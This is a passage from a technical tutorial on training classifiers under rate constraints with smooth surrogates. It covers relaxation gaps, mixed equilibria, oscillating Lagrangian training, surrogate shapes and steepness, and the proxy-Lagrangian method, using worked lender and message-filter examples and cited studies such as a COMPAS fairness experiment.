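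The true approval rate is 1 − b, so the correct cut-off is b = 0.8. In the true Lagrangian, b + λ·(1 − b − 0.2), lowering the cut-off by one point improves the objective and raises the approval rate by one point each, so the multiplier that balances the two is 1.

Integrating the sigmoid over the applicants gives the relaxed rate

r(b) = (1/a) · ln[ (1 + exp(a·(1 − b))) / (1 + exp(−a·b)) ]

At slope 5, setting r(b) to 0.2 and writing u for exp(−5b) gives 1 + e⁵·u = e·(1 + u), so u is 0.0118 and b is 0.888. With this cut-off, the lender approves 11.2% of applicants, just over half of the 20% the rule allows. The correct cut-off of 0.8 has a relaxed rate of 25.9%, so it counts as a violation during training.

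The multiplier is wrong as well. The derivative of the relaxed rate is

r′(b) = −[σ(a·(1 − b)) − σ(−a·b)]

which is −0.625 at b = 0.888. Raising the cut-off by one point lowers the relaxed rate by only 0.625 points, so the balancing multiplier is 1/0.625, or 1.60. A developer who reads the multiplier as the price of the rule, in lost objective per point of approval rate, would overestimate that price by 60%.

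Suppose the developer had worked out the true multiplier and set the cap R on λ to 1. At slope 5, the derivative of the relaxed rate never exceeds 0.85 in magnitude, so with λ = 1, lowering the cut-off always improves the training objective. Training would end at b = 0, with everyone approved and λ stuck at its cap. R − ‖λ̄‖ would then be zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about feasibility.

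At more extreme limits, either every cut-off satisfies the relaxed constraint or none does. At slope 5, the relaxed rate is 86.3% when the lender approves everyone and 13.7% when it approves no one. Under a limit of 90%, every cut-off satisfies the relaxed constraint, so the multiplier falls to zero and the lender approves 100% of applicants, which breaks the original rule. Under a limit of 10%, no cut-off satisfies the relaxed constraint, although any cut-off of 0.9 or more obeys the original rule. Without a cap, the multiplier grows indefinitely and drives b to 1, so the lender approves no one.

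### An 80% limit, where no single cut-off is stable

With a limit of 80%, the best cut-off that satisfies the relaxed constraint at slope 5 is b = 0.112, the mirror image of the previous one. Its true rate is 88.8%, so the relaxed constraint is now too loose, but training cannot settle at this cut-off.

The reason is the curvature of the relaxed rate, which bends downwards for cut-offs below 0.5 and upwards for cut-offs above it. At b = 0.112 and the balancing multiplier of 1.60, the Lagrangian is flat but at a local maximum. Its value there is 0.112, compared with 0.100 at b = 0 and −0.072 at b = 0.888. A player minimising the Lagrangian will therefore move away from b = 0.112 in one direction or the other.

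No other pair of a single cut-off and a multiplier is stable either. When the multiplier is below 1.32, the minimum is at b = 0, where the relaxed rate is above the limit, so the multiplier rises. When it is above 1.32, the minimum is at a cut-off of at least 0.748, where the relaxed rate is below 30%, so the multiplier falls. At 1.32, b = 0 and b = 0.748 both attain the minimum, and a mixture of the two can keep the multiplier constant if its average relaxed rate is exactly 80%. This requires using b = 0 with probability 88.9% and b = 0.748 with probability 11.1%, which gives an average true rate of 91.7%.

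The average cut-off of this mixture is 0.083, lower than the 0.112 of the best single relaxed-feasible model. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an objective at least as good as that of any relaxed-feasible model. The lender gains by exploiting the curvature of the sigmoid, and the true violation grows from 8.8 points to 11.7.

The relaxation causes the instability. With the true rate, the Lagrangian for the 80% limit is b + λ·(0.2 − b), which is constant in b when λ is 1, so the correct cut-off of 0.2 is an equilibrium by itself.

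A slope of 50 makes the relaxed rate nearly straight, but not quite:

| Limit | Slope | Best single relaxed-feasible cut-off | Its true rate | Equilibrium cut-offs | Average true rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.888 | 11.2% | 0.888 | 11.2% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 50 | 0.800 | 20.0% | 0 (12.9%), 0.917 (87.1%) | 20.2% | 1.02 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.112 | 88.8% | 0 (88.9%), 0.748 (11.1%) | 91.7% | 1.32 |
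| 80% | 50 | 0.200 | 80.0% | 0 (79.4%), 0.917 (20.6%) | 81.1% | 1.02 |

The best single cut-off is now almost exactly right under both limits. The equilibrium is less accurate because it puts weight on b = 0, the edge of the data, where the sigmoid undercounts approvals by ln 2/a, or 1.4 percentage points at slope a = 50. The model player exploits this undercount.

Under the 20% limit, the steeper slope turns a single-model equilibrium into a mixed one that slightly breaks the rule. The difference may not matter much in practice. At the balancing multiplier, the Lagrangian is 0.800 at the cut-off of 0.800 and 0.786 at b = 0, so the single cut-off is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.014. It is also a local minimum, so gradient training that starts nearby can stay there.

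### Why mixtures always exist when single models fail

The lender's problem is one case of a general difficulty. In a pure equilibrium, each player makes one fixed choice. A pure equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if the objective and the constraints are convex functions of the parameters, and the sets of allowed parameters and multipliers are convex and compact. Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, so this guarantee does not cover them.

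Cotter and colleagues illustrate the failure with a two-parameter problem. The parameters range over a rectangle, three linear constraints define a feasible triangle inside it, and the objective is strictly concave. The Lagrangian adds only linear terms to the objective, so it is also strictly concave, and its minimum lies at a corner of the rectangle for every choice of multipliers. All four corners are outside the triangle, so whichever corner the model player chooses violates at least one constraint, and the multiplier player responds by raising that constraint's weight.

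The earlier problem of minimising cos(x) under a limit on sin(x) fails for the same reason. With a limit of 0.6, the lowest cosine any single x can reach is 0.8. A mixture that picks x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise has an average cosine of 0.4 and an average sine of exactly 0.6. But each draw of π/2 exceeds the limit by as much as the range of x allows.

A mixed equilibrium exists whenever the functions are continuous and the sets of allowed parameters and multipliers are compact. Replacing counts with sigmoids makes the functions continuous. Cotter and colleagues also prove that the mixture needs at most m + 1 models for m constraints, with a single fixed set of multipliers. Every model in the mixture minimises the Lagrangian at those multipliers, so the mixture only has to give the right average of the m constraint values. Any average of points in m dimensions is also an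 average of at most m + 1 of them. The lender has one constraint, so it needs two cut-offs.

In practice, a step called "shrinking" finds a small mixture from T models saved during training. It measures the objective and constraints for each model, then uses a linear program to choose the probabilities that minimise the average objective while keeping the average constraints within tolerance. The program's best corner solution uses at most m + 1 of the saved models and is at least as good as the uniform mixture over all T.

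### Using a mixture

A mixture draws one of its models at random for each input and uses that model's decision. Under the 80% limit at slope 5, the lender always approves an applicant at x = 0.9 and approves an applicant at x = 0.5 with probability 88.9%. Each model still applies a hard threshold, so the relaxation gap remains.

The guarantee holds only on average over draws. A lender that drew one cut-off and kept it would have an 88.9% chance of approving everyone. Cotter and colleagues add that randomised models take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may seem less fair to people even when they improve the fairness statistics.

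Turning a mixture into one model by majority vote or by averaging parameters can violate the constraint that the mixture satisfied. A majority vote between the lender's two cut-offs, weighted by their probabilities, always picks b = 0 and approves everyone. Averaging the parameters gives b = 0.083, with a relaxed rate of 81.8%, which violates even the relaxed constraint. In convex problems, averaging the parameters preserves the constraint, because a convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function. The relaxed rate is concave in this range, so the inequality is reversed.

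### Training that goes round in circles

Gradient training on the lender's 80% problem would cycle. Suppose the multiplier changes slowly enough for the cut-off b to keep up. While b is 0, the relaxed rate is 86.3%, above the limit, so the multiplier rises. Gradient descent follows only the local slope, so b stays at 0 until the multiplier reaches 2.03, well past the tie at 1.32. Then b jumps to 1. This puts the relaxed rate far below the limit, so the multiplier falls and b slides back to 0.5. At a multiplier of 1.18, the local minimum that b has been following disappears, b drops to 0, and the cycle restarts.

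The multiplier ends each cycle where it began, so the average relaxed rate over a cycle is exactly 80%. The average true rate is about 91.5%, close to the equilibrium's 91.7%. But if a developer stops training and keeps the last model, about 90% of the time that model approves everyone, and otherwise it approves between none and half of the applicants.

Cotter and colleagues saw similar swings when they trained a neural network with 10 hidden units to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using the COMPAS data collected by the news organisation ProPublica. Among people who did reoffend, the constraint allowed the share predicted to do so in each of four groups (Black, white, female and male) to exceed the overall share by at most five percentage points. The error rate and the constraint violation kept oscillating during training, which Cotter and colleagues take as a sign that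 there may be no pure equilibrium.

Their results, which used the hinge rather than the sigmoid as the surrogate, show that using the last model can be risky. On the training data, the network exceeded the allowance by 11.5 points without constraints and by 12.8 points in the last model trained with hinge constraints for both players. The uniform mixture of models from training was little better, at 10.9 points. Because the hinge never undercounts, these violations suggest that training failed to reach equilibrium and did not satisfy even the relaxed constraints, rather than that there was a relaxation gap. Shrinking removed the violation on the training data, but the error rate was 37.1%, compared with 30.6% without constraints.

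A public notebook, notebook.community's *Oscillation compas*, repeats the experiment with no allowance for differences above the overall share. It uses the proxy-Lagrangian, in which true counts set the multipliers, so it tests whether training oscillates and whether mixtures help, but not what a relaxed constraint does. The network trained for 500 passes through the data without settling. All of these figures are for the training data:

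| Model | Error rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Last model, no constraints | 29.4% | 9.7 points |
| Uniform mixture of 500 saved models | 30.1% | 0.2 points |
| Mixture after shrinking | 29.4% | 0 |

Oscillation alone does not prove that no pure equilibrium exists. According to the notebook, one may exist that gradient methods have trouble finding. For example, the lender's true Lagrangian for the 80% limit, b + λ·(0.2 − b), has a pure equilibrium at b = 0.2 and λ = 1. Yet if both players follow its gradients in very small steps from a nearby point, they circle the equilibrium without getting any closer.

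### Stabilising a single model

Developers who want a single model can change the training procedure so that it converges. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that ordinary gradient training on the Lagrangian is guaranteed to converge only to solutions where the Lagrangian has a local minimum in the model parameters. It cannot converge to a solution where the Lagrangian curves downwards, as it does at the lender's b = 0.112. The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. If the penalty coefficient is large enough, the augmented Lagrangian curves upwards at every solution that meets some regularity conditions, so gradient training can converge there.

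Many developers instead keep the ordinary Lagrangian and change the multiplier update so that it also responds to the latest change in the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·g(θₜ) + ω·[g(θₜ) − g(θₜ₋₁)])

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the multiplier before it overshoots. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that this update has the same effect as the augmented Lagrangian. For equality constraints the two methods produce the same sequence of models, and for inequality constraints they converge to the same set of solutions. The equivalence requires one gradient step on the model per multiplier update. A larger ω damps the oscillations more but can make the problem numerically harder to solve.

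For the lender's 80% limit at slope 5, the augmented Lagrangian curves upwards at b = 0.112 once the penalty coefficient exceeds about 4.5. Training can then settle on that cut-off without a mixture or cycling. The relaxed rate there is exactly 80%, but the lender actually approves 88.8% of applicants.

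## Choosing the shape and steepness of the surrogate

Stabilising the training stops the lender's cut-off from cycling, but the relaxation gap remains because it comes from the sigmoid itself. A developer can change the curve's shape so that it never undercounts positive decisions, or make the curve steeper so that it miscounts fewer of them. Both changes have drawbacks. Worked examples without a cited source are direct calculations.

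### Surrogates that never undercount

If a surrogate is never below the indicator, as with the hinge, any model that meets the relaxed limit also meets the original one. This holds for any slope and any distribution of scores, and on average for a mixture of models. The plain sigmoid is sometimes below the indicator, but several related functions never are. In the table, t is a width and μ is a positive number.

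| Surrogate | Formula | Value far above the threshold | Ever below the indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | σ(a·s) | 1 | Yes, for scores above 0 |
| Doubled sigmoid | 2·σ(a·s) | 2 | No |
| Shifted and rescaled sigmoid | (1 + 1/μ)·σ(a·s + ln μ) | 1 + 1/μ | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + s/t) | No upper limit | No |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, 1 + s/t)) | 1 | No |
| Straight line | 1 + s/t | No upper limit | Yes, for scores below −t |

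A 5% limit on the doubled sigmoid is the same as a 2.5% limit on the plain sigmoid, which is the factor of two described earlier. A message far above the threshold counts as 2 however steep the curve is. Shifting the curve to the left before rescaling it reduces this overcounting. With μ = 10, a blocked message counts as at most 1.1.

The ramp in the table reaches 1 at the threshold. Goh and colleagues centre their ramp on the threshold, so it is too high on one side and too low on the other.

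A straight line is unsafe because very negative scores can cancel positive ones. With t = 1, one message at −20 contributes −19, which offsets 19 blocked messages with scores just above 0. Linear proxies are safe for some quantities that cannot go below zero. *Multinomial Subset Routing with Sum-Max Rewards and Operational Constraints* (Zhou and Huang, 2026) studies a system that assigns each task to experts by making M random draws. If each draw picks a given expert with probability q, that expert receives the task with probability 1 − (1 − q)^M. The paper replaces this probability with M·q, the expected number of times the expert is drawn. M·q is never smaller than the probability, so a cap on M·q also caps the expert's workload.

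One-sided surrogates also give a guarantee for differences between groups, where the factor of two did not help. A developer can apply the ramp to both shares in the positive form of the earlier rule, p⁺(A) + p⁻(B) ≤ 1.05. The lender that scores group A at +0.01 and group B at −0.01 gets a sum of 2 and correctly fails the constraint.

However, a fair classifier can also fail under the ramp. Suppose both groups' scores follow the same normal distribution, centred on the threshold with standard deviation 1. The true sum is 1, but the relaxed sum is larger because scores close to the threshold count towards both shares. The classifier fails at t = 0.2, where the relaxed sum is 1.08, but passes at t = 0.1, where it is 1.04.

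### What the guarantee costs

Under the 20% limit, the lender should approve 20% of applicants. The best cut-off that satisfies each relaxed constraint gives these approval rates:

| Surrogate | Setting | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | a = 5 | 11.2% |
| Doubled sigmoid | a = 5 | No cut-off passes |
| Doubled sigmoid | a = 50 | 10.0% |
| Hinge | t = 0.1 | 10.0% |
| Hinge | t = 0.01 | 5.3% |
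| Ramp | t = 0.1 | 15.0% |
| Ramp | t = 0.01 | 19.5% |
| Straight line | t = 0.1 | 42.0% |

With the doubled sigmoid at slope 5, the lender has no feasible cut-off. Even if it approves no one, its relaxed rate is 13.7% under the plain sigmoid and therefore 27.4% under the doubled one.

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) uses the doubled sigmoid as a baseline for planning the path of a self-driving lorry. The lorry must keep at least 0.605 metres from another vehicle with a probability of at least 95%. The baseline applies the sigmoid to the required squared distance minus the actual squared distance, with a slope of only 3 to avoid numerical problems. If everything the other driver might do led to the same distance, the relaxed constraint would require about 1.26 metres, more than twice the real requirement.

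With a hinge of width t, an applicant whose score is s above the threshold counts as 1 + s/t, so narrowing the hinge makes the overcounting worse. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) shows that no other convex function does better, because a convex function lies on or above its tangent. A convex surrogate that is never negative, equals 1 at the threshold and has slope k there is therefore at least max(0, 1 + k·s) everywhere, which is a hinge of width 1/k.

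The optimisation can choose the remaining parameter, the width, along with everything else. With the best width, the hinge constraint becomes a limit on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. For a 20% limit, the average of the highest 20% of scores must be at most 0. The lender's top 20% of applicants have an average rating of 0.9, so the cut-off has to be 0.9. Multiplying every score by 10 does not change the sign of this average, so the CVaR constraint does not depend on the scale of the scores, as a constraint with a fixed slope does.

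The surrogate penalises confident decisions. Filter 2 blocks 15 of 100 messages, which is within the limit of 20, but its 20 highest scores (15 at +5 and 5 at −2) average 3.25. To bring that average down to 0 and pass, the filter would have to lower the 15 blocked scores to about 0.67, which would not change any decision.

Zhou and Huang bound how much of the objective their linear surrogate loses, and their argument extends to any surrogate if the operator accepts a mixture of models. Suppose the best model under the original rule exceeds the relaxed limit by δ, and a more cautious model meets that limit with r to spare. Using the cautious model with probability δ/(r + δ), and the best model otherwise, meets the relaxed limit exactly. The relaxation loses at most that fraction of the difference in objective between the two models. For the lender's ramp with t = 0.1, δ is 0.05 and r is 0.15,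 so the loss is at most a quarter of the 20 points between approving 20% and approving no one, or 5 points, which is the loss shown in the table. Zhou and Huang also prove that their surrogate preserves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward when the only constraints are workload caps and the experts include a dummy that costs and contributes nothing.

### Capping the hinge

The ramp removes the hinge's main fault by subtracting a second hinge:

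ramp(s) = [max(0, s + t) − max(0, s)] / t

Hong, Yang and Zhang, in *Sequential Convex Approximations to Joint Chance Constrained Programs*, build an algorithm on this difference of two convex functions. At each round, they replace the subtracted function with its tangent at the current solution. A convex function lies above its tangent, so the replacement subtracts less and makes the constraint stricter. The new problem is convex, and its solution satisfies the ramp constraint and therefore the original one. Each solution is at least as good as the last, and the algorithm can start from the CVaR solution.

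Hong and colleagues also prove that as t shrinks to zero, the feasible set grows to the true one and the optimal value converges to the true optimum. Points that satisfy only the first-order conditions for an optimum, which are usually all that an algorithm can find, converge in the same way. The proofs assume that the scores are convex functions of the parameters, as in a linear classifier but not a deep network. They recommend the method only for problems with fewer than about 100 dimensions.

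Cao and Zavala drop the convexity assumption and use a sigmoid that they double, lower by 1 and cut off at zero:

max(0, 2·(1 + μ)/(μ + exp(−a·s)) − 1)

This function equals 1 at the threshold and 0 for scores below −ln(2 + μ)/a, and it never exceeds 1 + 2/μ. If the density of the scores is at most B, the function overestimates the true rate by at most B·ln(2 + μ)/a + 2/μ. Both terms approach zero if μ and a grow together. In the lender's problem, the rule for the slope gives a = 5·(μ + 1). The lender can then approve 14.8% of applicants when μ = 10 and 19.0% when μ = 100.

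Cao and Zavala prove that the surrogate problem's global optima converge to those of the original problem, but in their large experiments they could compute only local optima, which the proof does not cover.

A developer can also estimate whether a steeper curve is worth trying. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow Using the Inner-Outer Approximation Approach* (2018) solves a power-grid problem twice, with one surrogate that is too strict and one that is too lenient. The true optimum lies between the two optimal values, so if they are close, a steeper curve would gain little. In the lender's case, a strict ramp of width 0.1 allows 15% approvals, and a lenient one, which starts to rise only at the threshold, allows 25%.

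### Steeper curves and smaller gradients

The earlier bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/a, so a very steep sigmoid might seem to solve the problem. But its derivative with respect to the score is a·σ(a·s)·(1 − σ(a·s)), which is large only near the threshold:

| Margin | a = 1 | a = 10 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |

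The area under the derivative is always 1, because the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 at any steepness a. Half of that area lies within 1.1/a of the threshold and 90% within 2.9/a, so a steeper curve concentrates the gradient on fewer examples.

This makes the gradient noisy, because training estimates it from small batches. In the earlier filter example, harmless messages have normally distributed scores with mean −1.645 and standard deviation 1. In a batch of 256 harmless messages, about 16 lie within 2.9/a of the threshold at slope 10, and only 1 or 2 at slope 100. At slope 1,000, most batches contain none. The expected gradient with respect to a uniform shift in the scores stays close to 0.10, the density at the threshold. But the standard deviation of the batch estimate is about 25% of the expected gradient at slope 10, 80% at slope 100 and 250% at slope 1,000.

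A steep sigmoid can also stall training when the violations are far from the threshold. Suppose the limit is 20%, but 30% of harmless messages score +1. The slope is 10, and the loss would fall by 1 for each unit that these scores rise. The relaxed rate changes by only about 0.3 × 0.00045 per unit change in these scores, so the multiplier has to reach about 7,300 before the constraint outweighs the loss. With a multiplier step size of 10 and a violation of 10 percentage points, this takes about 7,300 updates. Once the scores have dropped to the threshold, the same multiplier acts on a derivative 5,500 times as large, so the model is likely to overshoot.

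The same problem arises in other kinds of constrained optimisation. BoTorch, Meta's library for optimising expensive experiments, multiplies the value of each candidate by a sigmoid of how well it satisfies each constraint. One of its functions has a default temperature of 0.001, which is a slope of 1,000. A candidate that violates a constraint by 1 then gets a weight of about exp(−1,000), which a computer rounds to zero. BoTorch therefore also offers a sigmoid with fatter tails and the option of working with the logarithm of the weight, which here is about −1,000 and still has a usable gradient. Taking logarithms works in BoTorch because it multiplies the weights together, but a rate constraint adds its sigmoid terms, so taking the logarithm of each term would change the constraint.

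### Steepening the curve during training

A common compromise is to train with a gentle slope, then increase it and continue from the current model. Cao and Zavala start from the CVaR solution and double μ in each round, which raises the slope. They prove that each feasible set contains the previous one, so the previous solution stays feasible after each increase and the best objective value cannot get worse.

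They compared this schedule with the CVaR constraint alone and with an earlier one-sided sigmoid at ten preset slopes. One problem was to maximise a wind turbine's power while keeping its peak load under a threshold with at least 50% probability. Another was to minimise the cost of a gas flare stack while keeping heat at ground level within a limit with at least 95% probability. The percentages in the table are the probabilities that each solution stayed within its limit.

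| Problem | CVaR | Best preset slope | Gradual steepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine, average power | 3.548 MW (74.8%) | 3.749 MW (66.9%) | 3.865 MW (58.3%) |
| Flare stack, cost | $121,170 (97.9%) | $116,472 (97.2%) | $109,488 (95.1%) |

Only four of the ten preset slopes worked on the wind turbine problem, because the five gentlest left no feasible solution and the steepest made the solver fail. In a smaller farm-planning problem with a known exact answer, gradually steepening the sigmoid closed about 90% of the gap between the CVaR solution and the optimum before numerical instability stopped it. When Cao and Zavala tightened the wind turbine's limit from 50% to 5%, neither sigmoid improved on CVaR, which did no better than forbidding overload in every scenario.

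The plain sigmoid has no such nesting, so a model can become infeasible when the slope rises. Filter 1 meets the 20% limit at slope 1 but exceeds it at slope 10. At slope 10, the derivative at its 30 scores of +0.2 is about 1, so training can still correct them. If the slope jumps straight from 1 to 50, the relaxed rate is 30% and the derivative is only 0.002. The multiplier update then uses the full violation, but the constraint's gradient barely changes the model.

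Training can also undo or accelerate a schedule that sets only the slope a, because the sigmoid's effective steepness depends on the product of a and the scale of the scores. A network can cancel a doubling of the slope by halving its scores. The usual classification losses also keep rewarding larger scores on examples that the model already classifies correctly, so the effective steepness can increase while a stays fixed.

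### Limiting a score instead of a share

Another approach limits a quantile of the scores. "At most 5% of harmless messages may be blocked" is equivalent to "the score that exactly 5% of harmless messages exceed must be at most 0". Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter (2019), in *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation*, recommend this form because its gradient comes from examples near the quantile, wherever that is, rather than near the threshold. If 30% of harmless messages score +1, the quantile is also +1 and those messages receive a full gradient.

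In a test on a one-variable problem, with exact formulas for both the probability and the quantile, a standard solver took 6 iterations on the quantile form whether the variable's range was narrow, wide or unbounded. On the probability form, it took 6 iterations with a narrow range and up to 36 with wider ranges. With no bounds, it wrongly reported that the problem seemed infeasible.

In principle, a quantile computed on a dataset needs no smoothing. With 10,000 harmless messages, the filter obeys the 5% limit exactly when the 501st highest score is at most 0. That score equals the sum of the 501 highest scores minus the sum of the 500 highest, which is again a difference of two convex functions if the scores are convex in the parameters. *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* (Li, Jiang and Jiang, 2026) uses this form in an algorithm that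 can start from an infeasible solution. The first version of the algorithm oscillated on nonlinear problems, so Li, Jiang and Jiang derived a more stable version with additional variables.

Börve and colleagues also avoid smoothing, by giving each scenario its own share of the permitted violation probability. A scenario with probability p may break the rule only if its share is at least p, and the shares can total at most 5%. They express this with smooth inequalities and three extra variables per scenario. This is practical for a handful of possible driver decisions, but 10,000 messages would need 30,000 extra variables. Each scenario is still either allowed to break the rule or not, because a share smaller than p doesn't permit a violation.

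### How much smoothing to keep

An exact count on the training data is not always the best target, because the data are only a sample. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues note that the unsmoothed quantile depends on a single example at a time, which creates kinks and false local optima. In their experiments, solutions from the smoothed version varied less between samples and had better objective values, while still staying within the limit on new data.

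Their error formula also implies how the width w should depend on the amount of data N. Smoothing reduces the variance of the estimated rate by an amount proportional to w/N and adds a squared bias proportional to w⁴. The total error is therefore smallest when w is proportional to N^(−1/3), so with a thousand times more data, the best curve is only ten times steeper.

Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026) face a similar trade-off in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*. They seek the policy that treats the fewest people while reaching a target average outcome, such as a level of school attendance. They smooth a single indicator for whether the whole policy misses its target. Their surrogate equals 1 when the estimated outcome is at or below the target and falls smoothly to 0 over a buffer of width ε above it. A wide buffer makes the policy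 treat more people than necessary, with an excess of order ε. A narrow buffer makes the surrogate steep, with a slope of up to 2/ε, so a sampling error of order 1/√N can change its value by an amount of order 1/(ε√N). The two effects balance when ε is of order N^(−1/4), and Dal Torrione and colleagues prove that their policy approaches the best one at the same rate.

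## Using the true count to set the multipliers

The multiplier update needs only the value of the constraint, not its derivative, so it can use the count itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (true rate − 0.05))

Cotter and colleagues based a training method on this observation. Training still updates the model using the gradient of a surrogate, but the true count determines the surrogate's weight. The worked examples below are direct calculations unless the text names a source.

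Filters 1 and 2 from earlier show the difference, because the relaxed constraint at slope 1 gives the wrong answer for both under their 20% limit. With a step size η of 10, one update changes the multiplier as follows.

| | True rate | Relaxed rate | Change in λ, relaxed rate | Change in λ, true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 30% | 17% | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Filter 2 | 15% | 25% | +0.5 | −0.5 |

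The true rate moves the multiplier in the right direction in both cases. For Filter 1, the sigmoid also gives a usable gradient. Its derivative at the 30 blocked scores is about 0.25, close to the maximum for slope 1, so a rising multiplier soon pushes those scores down.

Small batches are enough to estimate the true rate during training, because the estimation errors average out over many multiplier updates. Cotter and colleagues contrast this with penalties that apply only when a constraint is violated, which would require checking the whole dataset for violations before every step.

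### The lender's limits, met exactly

The lender who approves applicants above a cut-off b missed every limit when the sigmoid, at slope 5, was used both to train the model and to set the multiplier. Suppose the true approval rate now sets the multiplier, while the model still trains on the sigmoid. Under the 20% limit, a positive multiplier stays constant only when the lender approves exactly 20% of applicants, which means b = 0.8. At that cut-off, raising b by one point lowers the relaxed rate by 0.713 points, so a multiplier of 1/0.713, or 1.40, balances the penalty against the rest of the objective. No other cut-off does better at that multiplier, so this is an equilibrium with a single model.

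| Limit | Approved, sigmoid for both players | Approved, true rate for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 20% |
| 80% | 91.7% (mixture) | 80% (mixture) |
| 90% | 100% | 90% (mixture) |

The lender still needs a mixture under the 80% and 90% limits, because the model player still minimises a function with the sigmoid's curvature. The two cut-offs are still 0 and 0.748, but the true rate now determines their probabilities. Under the 80% limit, the lender uses b = 0.748 with probability 26.7% instead of 11.1%.

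The multiplier of 1.40 is still larger than the change in the optimal objective per unit change in the rule's limit, which is 1, because the multiplier also compensates for the relaxed rate changing more slowly than the true rate.

### Two functions for two players

Cotter and colleagues call a surrogate that only one player uses a "proxy". Write g₀ for the objective, gᵢ for the true constraints and g̃ᵢ for their surrogate versions. The proxy-Lagrangian game has two functions:

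L_θ(θ, λ) = λ₁ · g₀(θ) + Σ λᵢ₊₁ · g̃ᵢ(θ)

L_λ(θ, λ) = Σ λᵢ₊₁ · gᵢ(θ)

The model player minimises L_θ and the multiplier player maximises L_λ. With m constraints there are m + 1 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The extra weight, λ₁, applies to the objective. With one constraint, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ acts as the ordinary multiplier, so the lender's multiplier of 1.40 corresponds to λ₁ = 0.416 and λ₂ = 0.584.

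If a model violates a constraint, the multiplier player gains by moving weight to that constraint. If the model satisfies every constraint with room to spare, all the gᵢ are negative, so the player does best by putting all the weight on the objective, which contributes zero to L_λ.

In the ordinary Lagrangian game, one player's loss is the other's gain, but that no longer holds when the players have different functions. Finding a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a class for which no one knows an efficient algorithm. Cotter and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker outcome that they call a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the model player could gain almost nothing by switching to any one fixed model, and the multiplier player could gain almost nothing by following any fixed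 rule for reassigning its weights.

### How the weights change

The algorithm stores a square matrix M with m + 1 rows and columns. Each column adds up to 1, and all entries start equal. Every round has four steps:

1. Find the stationary distribution of M, which is the set of weights λ that satisfies Mλ = λ.
2. Take a gradient step on the model to lower L_θ.
3. Measure the true constraints and form the list Δ = (0, g₁(θ), ..., gₘ(θ)).
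4. Multiply the entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η · Δᵢ · λⱼ), then rescale each column to add up to 1.

Suppose there is one constraint, the model violates it by 10 percentage points in every round, and η is 10. All four entries of M and both weights start at 0.5. The first round multiplies the bottom row by exp(0.5), or 1.65. After rescaling, both columns are (0.378, 0.622), and so are the new weights. Because the weights now differ, the second round changes the columns by different amounts, giving (0.294, 0.706) and (0.246, 0.754). The new weights are the stationary distribution, (0.258, 0.742). The ratio λ₂/λ₁ goes from 1 to 1.65 to 2.88 over the two rounds.

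### Swap regret

The matrix M is meant to keep swap regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned, on average, by acting differently. External regret compares the player's earnings with those from repeating the best single choice in every round, while swap regret compares them with those from the best replacement rule, which can reassign the weight on each option separately. Column j of M holds the current replacement for option j.

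Suppose a model has two constraints, A and B, and training alternates between two states:

| Rounds | Weight on objective, A, B | Violation of A | Violation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1, 0, 0 | +10 points | −10 points |
| Even | 0, 0, 1 | −10 points | +10 points |

Over each pair of rounds, the multiplier player earns 10 points, all in the even round. Any fixed choice would earn zero, so external regret does not reveal the problem. In the odd round, the player puts all the weight on the objective while the model breaks limit A. Moving that weight to A would have earned another 10 points, and swap regret counts this missed gain. This matters because the theorem below weights each model in proportion to its round's λ₁, which in this example leaves only the model that breaks limit A.

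The problem cannot arise with a single constraint. Moving the objective's weight to the only constraint is the same as choosing that constraint in every round, so low external regret already rules out the violation. A filter with one 5% limit therefore does not need the matrix.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Let ε_θ be the most that the model player could gain by switching to a fixed model, ε_λ the multiplier player's swap regret, and λ̄₁ the average weight on the objective. The randomised model θ̄ picks each θₜ with probability proportional to λ₁ in round t. If every surrogate is at least as large as its true constraint, so that g̃ᵢ(θ) ≥ gᵢ(θ) for every model, then

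E[gᵢ(θ̄)] ≤ ε_λ / λ̄₁, for every constraint i

E[g₀(θ̄)] ≤ g₀(θ*) + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₁, for every model θ* that satisfies all the surrogate constraints

Neither bound is useful if λ̄₁ is close to zero. If some model θ′ satisfies every surrogate constraint with room γ, and B is the range of the objective, then

λ̄₁ ≥ (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B)

The first bound applies to the original constraints, counted with indicators. The second compares the mixture's objective only with that of models that satisfy the surrogate constraints. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee on the objective is no better than the one from using the surrogate for both players. They expect better solutions in practice because more models satisfy the original constraints than satisfy the surrogate ones.

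The surrogate can still keep training from choosing the best model that the rule allows. Suppose a filter is allowed to block up to 5% of harmless messages, and training chooses among three candidates.

| | Harmful messages missed | True rate | Hinge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| Filter B | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Filter C | 5% | 20% | 40% |

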